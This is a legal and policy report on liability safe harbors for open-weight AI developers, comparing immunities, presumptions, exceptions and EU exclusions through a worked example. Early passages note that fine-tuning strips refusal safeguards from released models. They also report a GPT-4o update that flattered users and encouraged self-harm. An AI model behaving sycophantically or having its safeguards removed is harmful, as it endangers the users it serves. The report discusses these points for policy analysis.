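# Liability safe harbors for developers of open-weight AI models

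## What a liability safe harbor is and why open weights complicate it

A liability safe harbor is a legal rule that removes or reduces civil liability for those who meet stated conditions. Civil liability is the obligation to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from a fine or a criminal sentence. Several proposals in the United States would give AI developers this protection. To qualify, a developer might have to test a model before release, publish documents about it, obtain a certificate or keep the model below a capability threshold. In return, anyone the model harmed would find it harder to sue the developer, or could not sue at all.

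Most AI safe harbor bills cover developers in general, and few name open models. But some developers keep a model on their own servers, while others publish it for anyone to copy and change. A condition that works well for a hosted model may have little effect once thousands of people hold copies.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so others can download, run and modify it. The developer that publishes the weights is the releaser, and anyone who then alters the model is a downstream modifier. People often call such models open source, although most releasers do not publish their training data or training code. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers through a website or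 a programming interface (an API) and never have a copy of the model.

Developers who release a model's weights lose control over how it is used. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why the usual safeguards don't carry over to open-weight models. Developers of closed models typically train them to refuse harmful requests, then add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Filters can be published alongside the weights, but a user can leave them out. Refusal training is only slightly harder to remove, because a user can reverse it by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant designs can only make this harder. Thousands of open text models already circulate in versions fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

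A developer that releases a model's weights also can't see what people do with copies on their own machines, whereas a company that runs a model through its own API can check who its customers are, keep logs and suspend accounts. The number of altered versions gives some idea of how much use goes unseen. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that favors open release, reports that developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

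Finally, whoever releases an open-weight model cannot recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but existing copies keep working.

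The same features make open models useful. Researchers can study them without asking permission, businesses can run them without sending confidential data to a third party, and small developers can adapt them to languages or trades that a large company would ignore. A legislature that made release too risky would lose those benefits too, which is one reason safe harbors appeal to people who otherwise want more liability for AI.

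### The law that applies without a harbor

AI developers are already subject to tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Each American state has its own version, so the outline below leaves out many differences among them.

The broadest tort is negligence. A claimant must prove a duty to take reasonable care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a company owes the duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never dealt with it. Courts treat a violation of a safety statute, or a failure to follow industry standards, as strong evidence of breach. Obeying the regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient. Causation can be hard to prove. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*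 (Ramakrishnan) explains that the claimant must connect the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. If the developer skipped a test, for example, the claimant must show that running it would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Courts often relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Negligence mainly covers physical injury and harm to property, and it covers purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances.

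Product liability makes those who sell or distribute a defective product answer for the harm it causes. Liability for a manufacturing flaw is strict, meaning it doesn't depend on carelessness, but many courts judge a flawed design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, describes that test as closer to negligence. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, though a federal trial court held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot was one. Even if other courts agree, Ramakrishnan thinks a release without any commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability, because it is not a commercial distribution. A company that gives weights away to help its other business might be covered.

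Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. They rarely add to the list, and they have generally declined to apply it to sellers of dangerous objects that the sellers no longer control. A legislature could apply it more broadly. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) suggested that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of both stolen and openly published weights. Arnold warned that penalizing companies only when their weights are stolen would give them a reason to publish, since published weights can't be stolen. Arnold also suggested softening the rule, either by letting developers apply for a safe harbor or by limiting liability to the largest developers.

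In practice, releasing software free of charge has mattered a great deal to liability. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, observes that open-source software has long eluded tort liability, partly because its licenses commonly disclaim all responsibility. But a license is an agreement with the user, and the duty of care extends to bystanders who agreed to nothing. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the case for excusing open AI rests on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from suit. On that view, developers get no protection merely for releasing a model free of charge and would need a statute to get it.

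### The bargain

A safe harbor reduces an injured person's claim against a developer in exchange for safety work the developer does in advance. The advocacy group Public Knowledge proposed one specifically for open models in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024). Under the proposal, a developer whose model was tested and certified before release would have met its duty of care and would be treated as leniently as developers of ordinary software have been. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that went without it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms.

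A developer will accept burdensome conditions for a safe harbor only if the liability it faces outside the harbor is worse. For a non-commercial releaser, existing law may not look very threatening, because product liability probably doesn't apply and negligence is hard to prove. If a legislature adds a harbor without also raising liability outside it, the legislature has less to bargain with. It can expect releasers either to ignore the harbor or to press for conditions that are easy to meet.

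Developers mainly hope a safe harbor will make their liability predictable. AI Frontiers says open developers face indeterminate liability, under standards that come largely from closed-source practice and assume the developer keeps custody of the model. Without a safe harbor, a jury decides after the injury what reasonable care required, but a safe harbor can let the developer know before release. Supporters also point to technologies that developed under limited liability. Hyperdimensional lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell phone towers.

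The public hopes a safe harbor will bring testing and disclosure that lawsuits alone may discourage. A company that looks for dangers in its model creates records that a claimant's lawyer can later use to show it knew of them. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious defect of tort law in a field where society relies on developers to discover the risks. He also notes that victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to prove that the attacker used a given open model than a given closed one, because an API can keep logs, while a developer receives none from a downloaded copy. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to choose open release, the riskier kind, though under negligence law it must weigh this advantage against the risk of looking careless. A harbor that demands serious testing could ease the problem of incriminating records, but it would not provide the missing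 logs.

A safe harbor takes away or weakens claims that injured people would otherwise have. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may shield developers who comply with regulation, but urge caution because courts can respond to new dangers faster than regulators and can demand more than the regulations do. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would limit safe harbors to bona fide non-commercial research that strictly meets defined criteria, and would otherwise hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards. How much claimants lose also depends on the legal form, because an immunity ends a case, while a presumption of reasonable care only makes it harder to win.

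### Other rules that share the name

Lawyers also use "safe harbor" for deemed compliance, a rule that treats meeting one set of requirements as meeting another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, applies the term to a clause in the state's SB 315, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits. Under the clause, a developer can satisfy the state's rules by following a designated federal standard if that standard is substantially equivalent and requires audits at least as rigorous. The attorney general enforces the act, and private parties cannot sue under it. The clause thus concerns what the developer owes the state and does not by itself block a negligence suit, which rests on separate law.

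Researchers who test AI systems for flaws ask for a separate safe harbor, an assurance that companies won't sue them or close their accounts over good-faith testing. This would not settle what a developer owes to anyone its model injures. Open weights make the researchers' need less urgent because someone with a private copy has no account to lose, though license terms can still cause trouble.

A plain exemption also differs from a safe harbor. SB 315 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer avoids those duties without having to do anything in return, but an injured person can still sue it for negligence. Such a threshold becomes a liability safe harbor only if the statute also limits lawsuits against developers that stay below it.

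### An example: A, B, C and D

Suppose that company A tests a model and publishes its weights. B downloads the model, removes the safeguards and republishes it. C uses B's version and causes D a loss of $10 million. D sues A, perhaps because B is anonymous and C has no money. Assume for now that no safe harbor applies. What would A and D dispute?

They would start with whether A's model was involved. D needs evidence that C used B's version, and A has no logs to provide. Even if D finds that evidence, A can reply that C would have done just as well with another model or with none.

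The next issues are what A's tests covered, what they found, how easily B removed the safeguards, and whether A had considered that someone would. D will argue that this kind of misuse was foreseeable, and can cite public warnings from AI experts and companies, possibly including A. A will argue that B and C made their own choices. Arnold cautions that courts may treat deliberate wrongdoing, or an alteration of the model, as an intervening cause that breaks the causal chain between developer and victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the modern trend is for courts to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse, but they note that some courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable.

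B's responsibility depends partly on whether B only removed the model's refusals, exposing abilities that A had built, or trained in something new. *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es blog post on the open-weight debate, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices. That principle is of limited help here, because A controlled training and release, B the alteration, and C the misuse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that supplies weights to a university, which then carelessly fine-tunes them for medical diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable unless it had some reason to distrust the university. But that developer chose its partner, whereas A published to everyone and had no chance to vet B, a fact that either side could use in its favor.

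The type of loss behind the $10 million also matters. If C's attack wrecked D's machinery, D has suffered property damage, which negligence law readily covers. If D lost only profits, A may argue that it owed no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. If D adds a product liability claim, that claim may depend on whether the release served A's business, so the parties will argue over A's motives for publishing.

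A safe harbor would add another dispute, over whether the tests A ran on its own version should count when B's version harmed D.

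## How each form of protection changes a lawsuit

The legal form of the protection largely determines how much A's tests help it against D. Suppose D sues A for negligence in a federal court in California. The court follows federal procedure but applies California law to the claim, including the state's rules on who must prove what. A will first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. If the judge refuses, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, a stage called discovery. A can then ask for summary judgment, on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. If that fails, the case goes to trial, and a jury that finds for D also sets the damages. Most suits settle before trial, but the settlement amount depends on what both sides think a jury would do.

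### Ordinary negligence

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that D's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. D doesn't have A's test results yet, so the complaint has to rest on what an outsider can find out. Open weights help D here because an expert can download A's original model and measure how quickly the safeguards can be removed, without asking A. The result won't show what A knew, but it will suggest what a competent test would have found.

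If the claim survives, D can generally obtain any relevant, unprivileged records, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. These would include A's test reports and staff messages about the decision to release. A may object that the files contain trade secrets. According to the official comments on California's Evidence Code, which Ford Motor Co. (2020) reproduced in a court filing, the trade secret privilege applies only if the interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in seeing justice done in the case. The judge can read the documents in private to decide. Judges also commonly let lawyers and experts see sensitive files on condition that they keep them confidential.

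At trial, the California Legislature's *Evidence Code Section 521* (1965) places the burden of proof on whoever claims that someone failed to take care, which here is the plaintiff. The plaintiff must persuade the jury that the developer was more likely careless than not, and must prove causation and damage to the same standard. If the evidence leaves the jurors undecided, the plaintiff loses. The developer doesn't have to prove anything, although the jury may distrust it if it offers weak evidence when it could have produced better.

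If D has a 40% chance of winning $10 million, D's expected recovery is $4 million. This percentage and those below are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has data on suits like this one.

### Immunity and affirmative defenses

An immunity defeats D's claim even if A was careless, so the parties argue about whether A met the conditions and whether an exception applies, rather than about reasonable care. An affirmative defense can have the same effect. The two categories overlap because defendants often have to raise an immunity as an affirmative defense. In *Gomez v. Toledo* (1980), the Supreme Court required a public official to do so. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cites that case for the rule that a claimant need not anticipate an affirmative defense in the complaint.

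This rule makes it harder for A to end the case early. In *Luna Vanegas v. Signet Builders, Inc.* (FindLaw), a construction worker sued for overtime pay. The employer invoked an exemption for farm work, and the trial judge dismissed the suit on that ground, but the appeals court reversed. It held that an affirmative defense belongs in the defendant's formal answer and that this employer had to prove the exemption. It added that a complaint will rarely establish a defense clearly enough for immediate dismissal. The exemption depended on facts that the complaint didn't cover, such as whether farmers usually build their own livestock sheds.

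A safe harbor might be much easier to establish. If the only condition is a certificate, A can attach it to the answer and ask for judgment soon afterward. If A must show that it behaved in a certain way, the court will need evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill with the number SB 3444, contains conditions of both sorts. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, which a judge could confirm from a website. It would also have to have adhered to the protocol before release, and D could hardly contest that without seeing A's records. (D's own loss is too small for this bill, which covers only disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page lists the bill as back in the Senate's Assignments Committee since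 May 2026.)

A safe harbor's form and conditions also affect which of the developer's records the plaintiff can see. Judges often postpone other discovery until they have decided whether an immunity applies, so the plaintiff may lose without seeing any internal documents. With an affirmative defense, if the developer claims that it followed its protocol, the plaintiff can request records that show whether it did. But if the developer relies on a certificate, the plaintiff may get little more than the certificate and the application for it.

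An affirmative defense can protect a developer almost as much as immunity does. As first written, California's SB 813 made certification by a private body an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) called this "near total immunity." If a plaintiff with a $10 million claim has a 1% chance of proving intent, the expected recovery falls to $100,000.

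### Two kinds of presumption

The senator who introduced SB 813 later agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A presumption is an assumption that a court must make once a party has established some other fact. If A established that it holds a certificate, the court would assume that A had been careful. California has two kinds of presumption, and they differ in what D must do to overcome the assumption.

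One kind of presumption affects only the burden of producing evidence. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 604* (1965), the jury must assume the presumed fact until someone introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding. The presumption then no longer applies, and the jury decides from the evidence alone. In the official comments' example, if the sender proves that a letter was mailed, the jury must find that it arrived unless there is believable evidence that it didn't. Once the addressee denies receiving it, the presumption ends, although the jury may still infer that the letter arrived because mailed letters usually do. In D's case, an expert's testimony that any competent developer would have tested for the removal of safeguards could end the presumption. The jury could still treat the certificate as one piece of evidence that A had been careful.

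The other kind shifts the burden of proof, also called the burden of persuasion. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code § 606* (1965), the party opposing the presumption must prove that the presumed fact is false, not merely produce some contrary evidence. *Evidence Code § 605* reserves this stronger effect for presumptions that serve a public policy beyond settling the case at hand, such as the policy in favor of the validity of marriage. A person who challenges the validity of a marriage must prove that it is invalid, so the marriage stands if the evidence is evenly balanced. A court might put a safe harbor presumption in this class because its purpose is to encourage developers to seek certification.

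But D already has to prove that A was careless. According to the comments that Ford Motor Co. reproduced, a presumption "can have no effect on the case" if the party opposing it already carries the same burden, and the judge then shouldn't mention it to the jury. The weaker kind of presumption also adds hardly anything, since a claimant who produces no evidence of carelessness loses anyway. In an ordinary California negligence suit, then, a bare presumption of reasonable care mostly restates existing law.

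A safe harbor presumption could matter more where another rule makes D's task easier. California's *Evidence Code section 646* covers res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. It creates a presumption against the defendant that drops out once the defendant produces contrary evidence. *Evidence Code section 669* (1967) presumes a lack of due care, under certain conditions, when a defendant has violated a statute, and this presumption shifts the burden of proof. If A broke a safety law but also held a certificate, the safe harbor presumption would conflict with the one in section 669. California courts once had juries weigh conflicting presumptions, until the drafters of the 1965 code rejected the practice as intellectually impossible. A legislature that creates a safe harbor presumption would do well to specify which one prevails.

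A legislature could also strengthen the presumption by requiring clear and convincing evidence to rebut it, a standard well above "more likely than not." SB 813's replacement text would instead have let D overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary," which sounds closer to the weaker kind of presumption. The text also would have offered no protection against a strict product liability claim.

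Suppose the presumption lowers D's chance of winning from 40% to 30%. D's expected recovery is then $3 million. A ten-point drop is probably too large for a bare presumption under California law. The drop would have to come from the impression that an official certificate makes on jurors, and A could show them the certificate without any presumption. D would still get A's test records, because D needs them to prove carelessness.

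There is also a case for the opposite presumption, which would make A prove that it took care. The official comments list the factors that courts consider when they reassign a burden of proof, including which party knows the facts and which can get the evidence. For example, a warehouse that receives goods in sound condition and then loses them must prove that it wasn't negligent. Similarly, A knows how it tested its model and D doesn't. The argument is weaker for events after release, because A may know as little as D about what B and C did.

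### A bar on punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant and come on top of compensation. To win them in California, D must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A might have to pay them if its managers released the model after its staff had warned that it would help attackers.

If a safe harbor bars only punitive damages, D's suit goes through the same motion to dismiss and the same trial over carelessness. D still sees the internal test records, though A could refuse requests relevant only to punitive damages, such as those about its wealth. Suppose D also had a 5% chance of winning $20 million in punitive damages. The bar would reduce D's total expected recovery from $5 million to $4 million without affecting D's compensation.

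This protection is mild, but it would partly answer Ramakrishnan's worry that tort law discourages companies from looking for dangers. D could still use a frank warning in A's files as evidence of negligence, but no longer to multiply the award.

### How exceptions limit the protection

Most immunities have exceptions for serious misconduct, and these exceptions largely determine how much of D's claim is left. Suppose A's testers reported before release that anyone could remove the safeguards in an hour, and A's managers published the weights without doing anything about it.

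An exception for intent would barely help D, because A didn't want anyone to attack D and didn't know that an attack was practically certain. An exception for recklessness is more promising. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and the testers' report is evidence that A knew of one. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, and D can prove it without showing what A knew. If A had run no tests, D might still succeed under a gross negligence exception but would struggle to prove recklessness. Fraud generally requires a knowingly false statement that the victim relied on. D never read anything that A published, so a fraud exception would help A's customers more than a bystander like D.

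Legislators have chosen different exceptions. The PREP Act, a federal statute already in force, protects those who develop, make, distribute or administer vaccines and other products in a public health emergency. The only exception is willful misconduct, according to *PREP Act Questions and Answers* from ASPR, the federal health agency responsible for emergency preparedness. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* adds that the misconduct must have caused death or serious physical injury. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a Senate bill on AI that professionals use in serving clients. It would withhold immunity for recklessness as well as willful misconduct, and would leave state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place. SB 3444 would withhold protection from developers that caused the harm intentionally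 or recklessly. None of the three has an exception for gross negligence.

SB 813's original defense excluded only intentional misconduct. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a coalition of advocacy groups objected that a developer could recklessly cut corners and escape liability. If an armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, the developer of a certified system would owe nothing. The committee added that companies deploying a certified model would have an incentive not to examine its dangers, since dangers they didn't know about couldn't be used to prove intent. An exception for recklessness has a similar weakness. A gross negligence exception reduces the problem because a company that obviously should have looked for dangers can't easily use ignorance as an excuse. Requiring demanding tests as a condition of protection can also reduce it.

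The wording also affects who must prove the exception. Because SB 813 excluded "claims of intentional misconduct," D would presumably have had to bring such a claim and prove it. SB 3444 makes the absence of intent and recklessness a condition of protection. A court could read that as requiring A to prove it wasn't reckless, in which case A would lose if the jury couldn't decide.

D may also have trouble getting that far. The best evidence of recklessness is in A's files, but D usually can't demand the files until the judge has accepted that the complaint plausibly alleges recklessness. The missing facts could come from a whistleblower, a leaked report, or A's own publications if they acknowledge the danger. D's tests of the downloaded weights would help less than in a negligence suit, because they can't show what A's managers were thinking.

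Suppose D's chance of winning is 15% if gross negligence defeats the protection, 6% if recklessness is required and 1% if intent is required. D's expected recovery is then $1.5 million, $0.6 million or $0.1 million. These figures may overstate what D would get, because D has to find a lawyer. If the lawyer advances $600,000 in costs and takes a third of any award, a win brings the lawyer about $3.3 million, so the case is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 18%. The suit is viable under ordinary negligence and under the presumption, but D would probably never file it under any of these three exceptions.

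### Who gets the protection

It matters a great deal to D whether a harbor protects only A or others as well. California generally lets a victim collect all of an economic loss from any party at fault, however small that party's share of the blame. D can therefore seek the full $10 million from A, even if a jury finds B and C mostly responsible. If the harbor protects only A, D can still sue B and C. Those claims are worth nothing in this example because B is anonymous and C has no money, but the claim against B could be worth a lot if B were a large company selling its own version of the model.

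SB 813's original defense attached to the certified model or application, so anyone the victim sued could invoke it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that puts certified driving software in its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover from neither the developer nor the fleet owner. The replacement text protected only the developer. Under either version, B would first have to show that its altered model was still the certified model.

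SB 3444 would be narrower still. It would protect only a person or organization that has trained a frontier model, which the bill defines as one that took more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million in computing costs to train. It would not protect someone who only fine-tunes such a model or uses it in a business.

The U.S. Congress bill defines a developer much more broadly, as anyone who creates or modifies an AI product or distributes it under their own brand. B could qualify by publishing the required documents for its own version, at least when a professional such as a doctor uses that version with a client. C is not a professional serving a client, so neither A nor B could use the bill against D.

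The PREP Act protects nearly everyone from developer to user, but it provides for a public fund to compensate people who suffer serious injuries. None of these AI bills has such a fund. Another Illinois bill, *SB3502*, takes the opposite approach to downstream changes and would make deployers liable as developers if they materially and substantially altered the product. Such a rule gives D another defendant to sue, if D can find out who made the changes.

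### The forms compared

The recovery figures below use the assumed odds from D's case and leave out punitive damages.

| Form of protection | What D must prove | What A must prove | Does D see A's internal documents? | Expected recovery on $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary negligence) | Carelessness, causation and damage | Nothing | Yes, if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss | $4 million |
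| Immunity with an exception for recklessness | Causation, damage and usually recklessness | That it met the conditions; under some wordings, that it wasn't reckless | Often not, because the judge may decide on immunity first | $0.6 million |
| Affirmative defense that only intent defeats | Causation, damage and intent | That it met the conditions | Mainly records that bear on the conditions | $0.1 million |
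| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Carelessness, causation and damage, sometimes to a higher standard | The fact that triggers the presumption, such as a certificate | Yes | $3 million, or closer to $4 million for a bare presumption in California |
| Bar on punitive damages only | Carelessness, causation and damage | That it met any conditions for the bar | Yes, except records that bear only on punishment | $4 million |

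## Protection for open-model and open-source release as such

The bills discussed so far would protect A for holding a certificate or publishing certain documents, whether or not A also published its weights. A few American proposals and several European laws base protection on open release itself. The American proposals mostly attach conditions that the releaser must meet. Protection under the European laws depends on the license and on whether the releaser was doing business, and does not require testing.

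### A certificate for open models

In March 2024 Public Knowledge sent its proposal for certifying open models to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was collecting comments on models with widely available weights. In the comment, Garcia and colleagues argued that AI developers in general should bear more responsibility than software companies do. Software companies disclaim almost all responsibility in their licenses, and courts have generally let them, but courts would usually not let a maker of power tools or toys do the same. Garcia and colleagues would hold AI developers to something closer to the toymaker's standard, with an exception for open models that pass a test before release.

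In describing the test, the comment mentions "safety and ethical standards," compares the process to the rules for cars and medicines, and says certificates would probably need periodic renewal. It doesn't set a pass mark or name a certifying body, though elsewhere it favors a central AI regulator working alongside industry-specific agencies.

The protection is also loosely defined. Read literally, the promise that a certified developer has met its duty of care defeats D's negligence claim. The developer would also get the lenient treatment given to traditional software, but that leniency comes largely from license terms, and D never accepted A's license. The proposal has no exception for recklessness and leaves open whether A's certificate still counts after B has altered the model.

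Strict liability for uncertified models would leave A much worse off than it is today. D would no longer have to prove that A was careless, only link the loss to A's model and show that A could have foreseen it. Suppose this raises D's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. D's $10 million claim is then worth $6 million against an uncertified A and close to nothing against a certified one. Adding the same certificate to existing law, without strict liability, would save A only $4 million.

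The comparison with cars and medicines supports the testing more than the protection from liability. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though federal regulators had approved its label. Carmakers and drug companies can also recall a product that turns out to be dangerous, but A can't.

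The proposal's effect on a developer would depend on the type of organization. A large firm could easily pay for certification. A startup would probably have to pay too, since investors would dislike strict liability. A nonprofit that couldn't afford the tests would be worse off than under existing law, which probably exposes it only to negligence claims. Garcia and colleagues say that regulation should scale with a developer's size, computing power and commercial purpose, but they don't apply this to the certificate. Subsidizing certification for small developers would be one way to do so.

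### Strict liability with a way out

In 2023, Arnold suggested to the Senate strict liability for a narrower danger, the malicious use of a powerful model. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter criminals who know they are breaking the law, and they seldom have the money to compensate anyone. Arnold also suggested two ways to soften the rule, which would affect A quite differently. Developers could apply for a safe harbor, or the rule could cover only the largest developers.

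Because A would have to apply for protection, rather than attach a certificate to its answer in court, someone in government would presumably have to decide before any injury whether A's release deserved it. Arnold doesn't specify the conditions, but elsewhere the statement recommends that Congress require developers to test for capabilities that people could misuse and to build in safeguards that users can't easily remove. If an agency made the second requirement a condition of the harbor, no open-weight model could qualify today, since fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from any of them. Open-weight models could qualify if the harbor required only the testing.

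Limiting strict liability to the largest developers would be simpler, though this is an exemption rather than a safe harbor. Smaller developers would stay under ordinary negligence law. If A is a nonprofit or a startup, D's claim is still worth $4 million. If A is one of the largest firms, D no longer has to prove carelessness but still has to show that C used a version of A's model. Arnold would also let victims of AI collect their full loss from any responsible party, as California already does for economic losses.

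Arnold justifies the size limit by arguing that the largest developers have the resources to secure the most powerful systems. This holds only while the largest companies make the most dangerous models, and Garcia and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that smaller models were already rivaling the largest ones. A limit based on company size would leave D with the harder claim whenever a small developer released a dangerous model, and a small developer is also less likely to have $10 million.

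Arnold also suggested that Congress support secure, subsidized platforms such as the National AI Research Resource, a federal project that gives researchers access to computing power. Researchers could then study a model without the developer publishing it. This would preserve some of the scientific value of open release, but it would not help businesses that want to run a private copy.

### Later proposals

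Proposals from 2025 and 2026 have offered open releasers little protection against someone like D. The research safe harbor in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* has four conditions. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, would require that:

- the developer is a nonprofit;
- its primary purpose is scientific research and not product development;
- it releases everything for non-commercial use under a share-alike license, which obliges anyone who adapts the work to pass it on under the same terms;
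- only verified researchers get access.

The last condition rules out A in every version of the example, because A published to everyone. A developer that doesn't qualify could ask "an appropriate democratic body" for an exemption and justify its need for one. Atkinson is mainly concerned with copyright, contracts and privacy, so it isn't clear that even a qualifying developer would be safe from an injury claim. According to the article, a company that publishes unlawful material can't escape responsibility by saying it can't correct the copies.

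The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, has "safe harbor for open weights" in its subtitle, but the protection it proposes is from antitrust law. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and against rivals who copy their models. The brief would grant it on the condition that companies commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. D's suit against A would go ahead as before, and there might be more suits like it because more companies would be publishing weights.

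The guest commentary in AI Frontiers makes almost the opposite offer. It accepts that government could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations, share the results with public bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and document why they decided to release. It doesn't ask for liability protection in return, though it complains at length about uncertain liability. Those requirements would be reasonable conditions for a safe harbor, and a legislature could grant protection to developers who meet them.

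It would need someone to do the testing. After collecting comments, NTIA recommended that the federal government set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available. But the government's current, nominally voluntary review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should cover them, and considers the objection that testing an open model's safety controls is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. That objection has some force, but much less if the test measures what the model can do without those controls.

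### What the industry has asked for

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and IBM, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed. By August 3, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories.

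The signatories want wider access to computing power, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They don't ask for a safe harbor or mention liability. The "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" they call for are a response to companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

Either side could nevertheless quote one passage in a case like D's. In it, the signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. If A had signed, D could use the passage to show that A knew before release that it couldn't undo a mistake. A could use it to show that it had no power over B.

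An opinion article in the Washington Examiner comes closer to asking for protection. It argues that government should not make developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build," though it would require openness about serious security incidents. As a legal rule, this would probably end D's case against A, because B and C are such third parties. A would not have had to test anything to qualify.

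Much of this advocacy is about China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Supporters of protection can argue that American liability burdens only American releasers, since a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States has little to fear from D's judgment. Such a developer would also gain little from an American safe harbor, so it would have little reason to meet the conditions. Stricter conditions would therefore improve the testing of American models but do little about the foreign models that many people download.

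### Europe's exclusions

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing open-source exceptions into law. Only one of the three main statutes, the new Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation for injured people. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI, but does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity."

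The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, which is the law an injured person sues under. A model placed on the market earlier stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software.

The directive's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, give some guidance on what counts as commercial. Software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading software to a public repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a nonprofit usually isn't either. But the directive does cover products that a business gives away in the course of its commercial activity.

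The directive might not help D, because only natural persons can claim under it and it doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If D is a company whose machinery C wrecked, D can't recover under the directive, whether A is a nonprofit or a large company. The exclusion matters if D is a private individual injured by a defective model. It protects a nonprofit from strict liability, but D keeps any fault-based claim under national law, such as one for carelessness.

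In some cases, the directive also makes someone else liable. If a medical device company builds A's free model into a device it sells, the company is liable for defects in the model even though A is not. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially is also liable. This division is sensible when a business stands between A and the injured person, but it doesn't help against B, who is anonymous and charges nothing.

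The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software. According to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026), it largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and creates a lighter regime for "open-source software stewards." A steward is an organization, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities, but it doesn't face the fines that manufacturers do.

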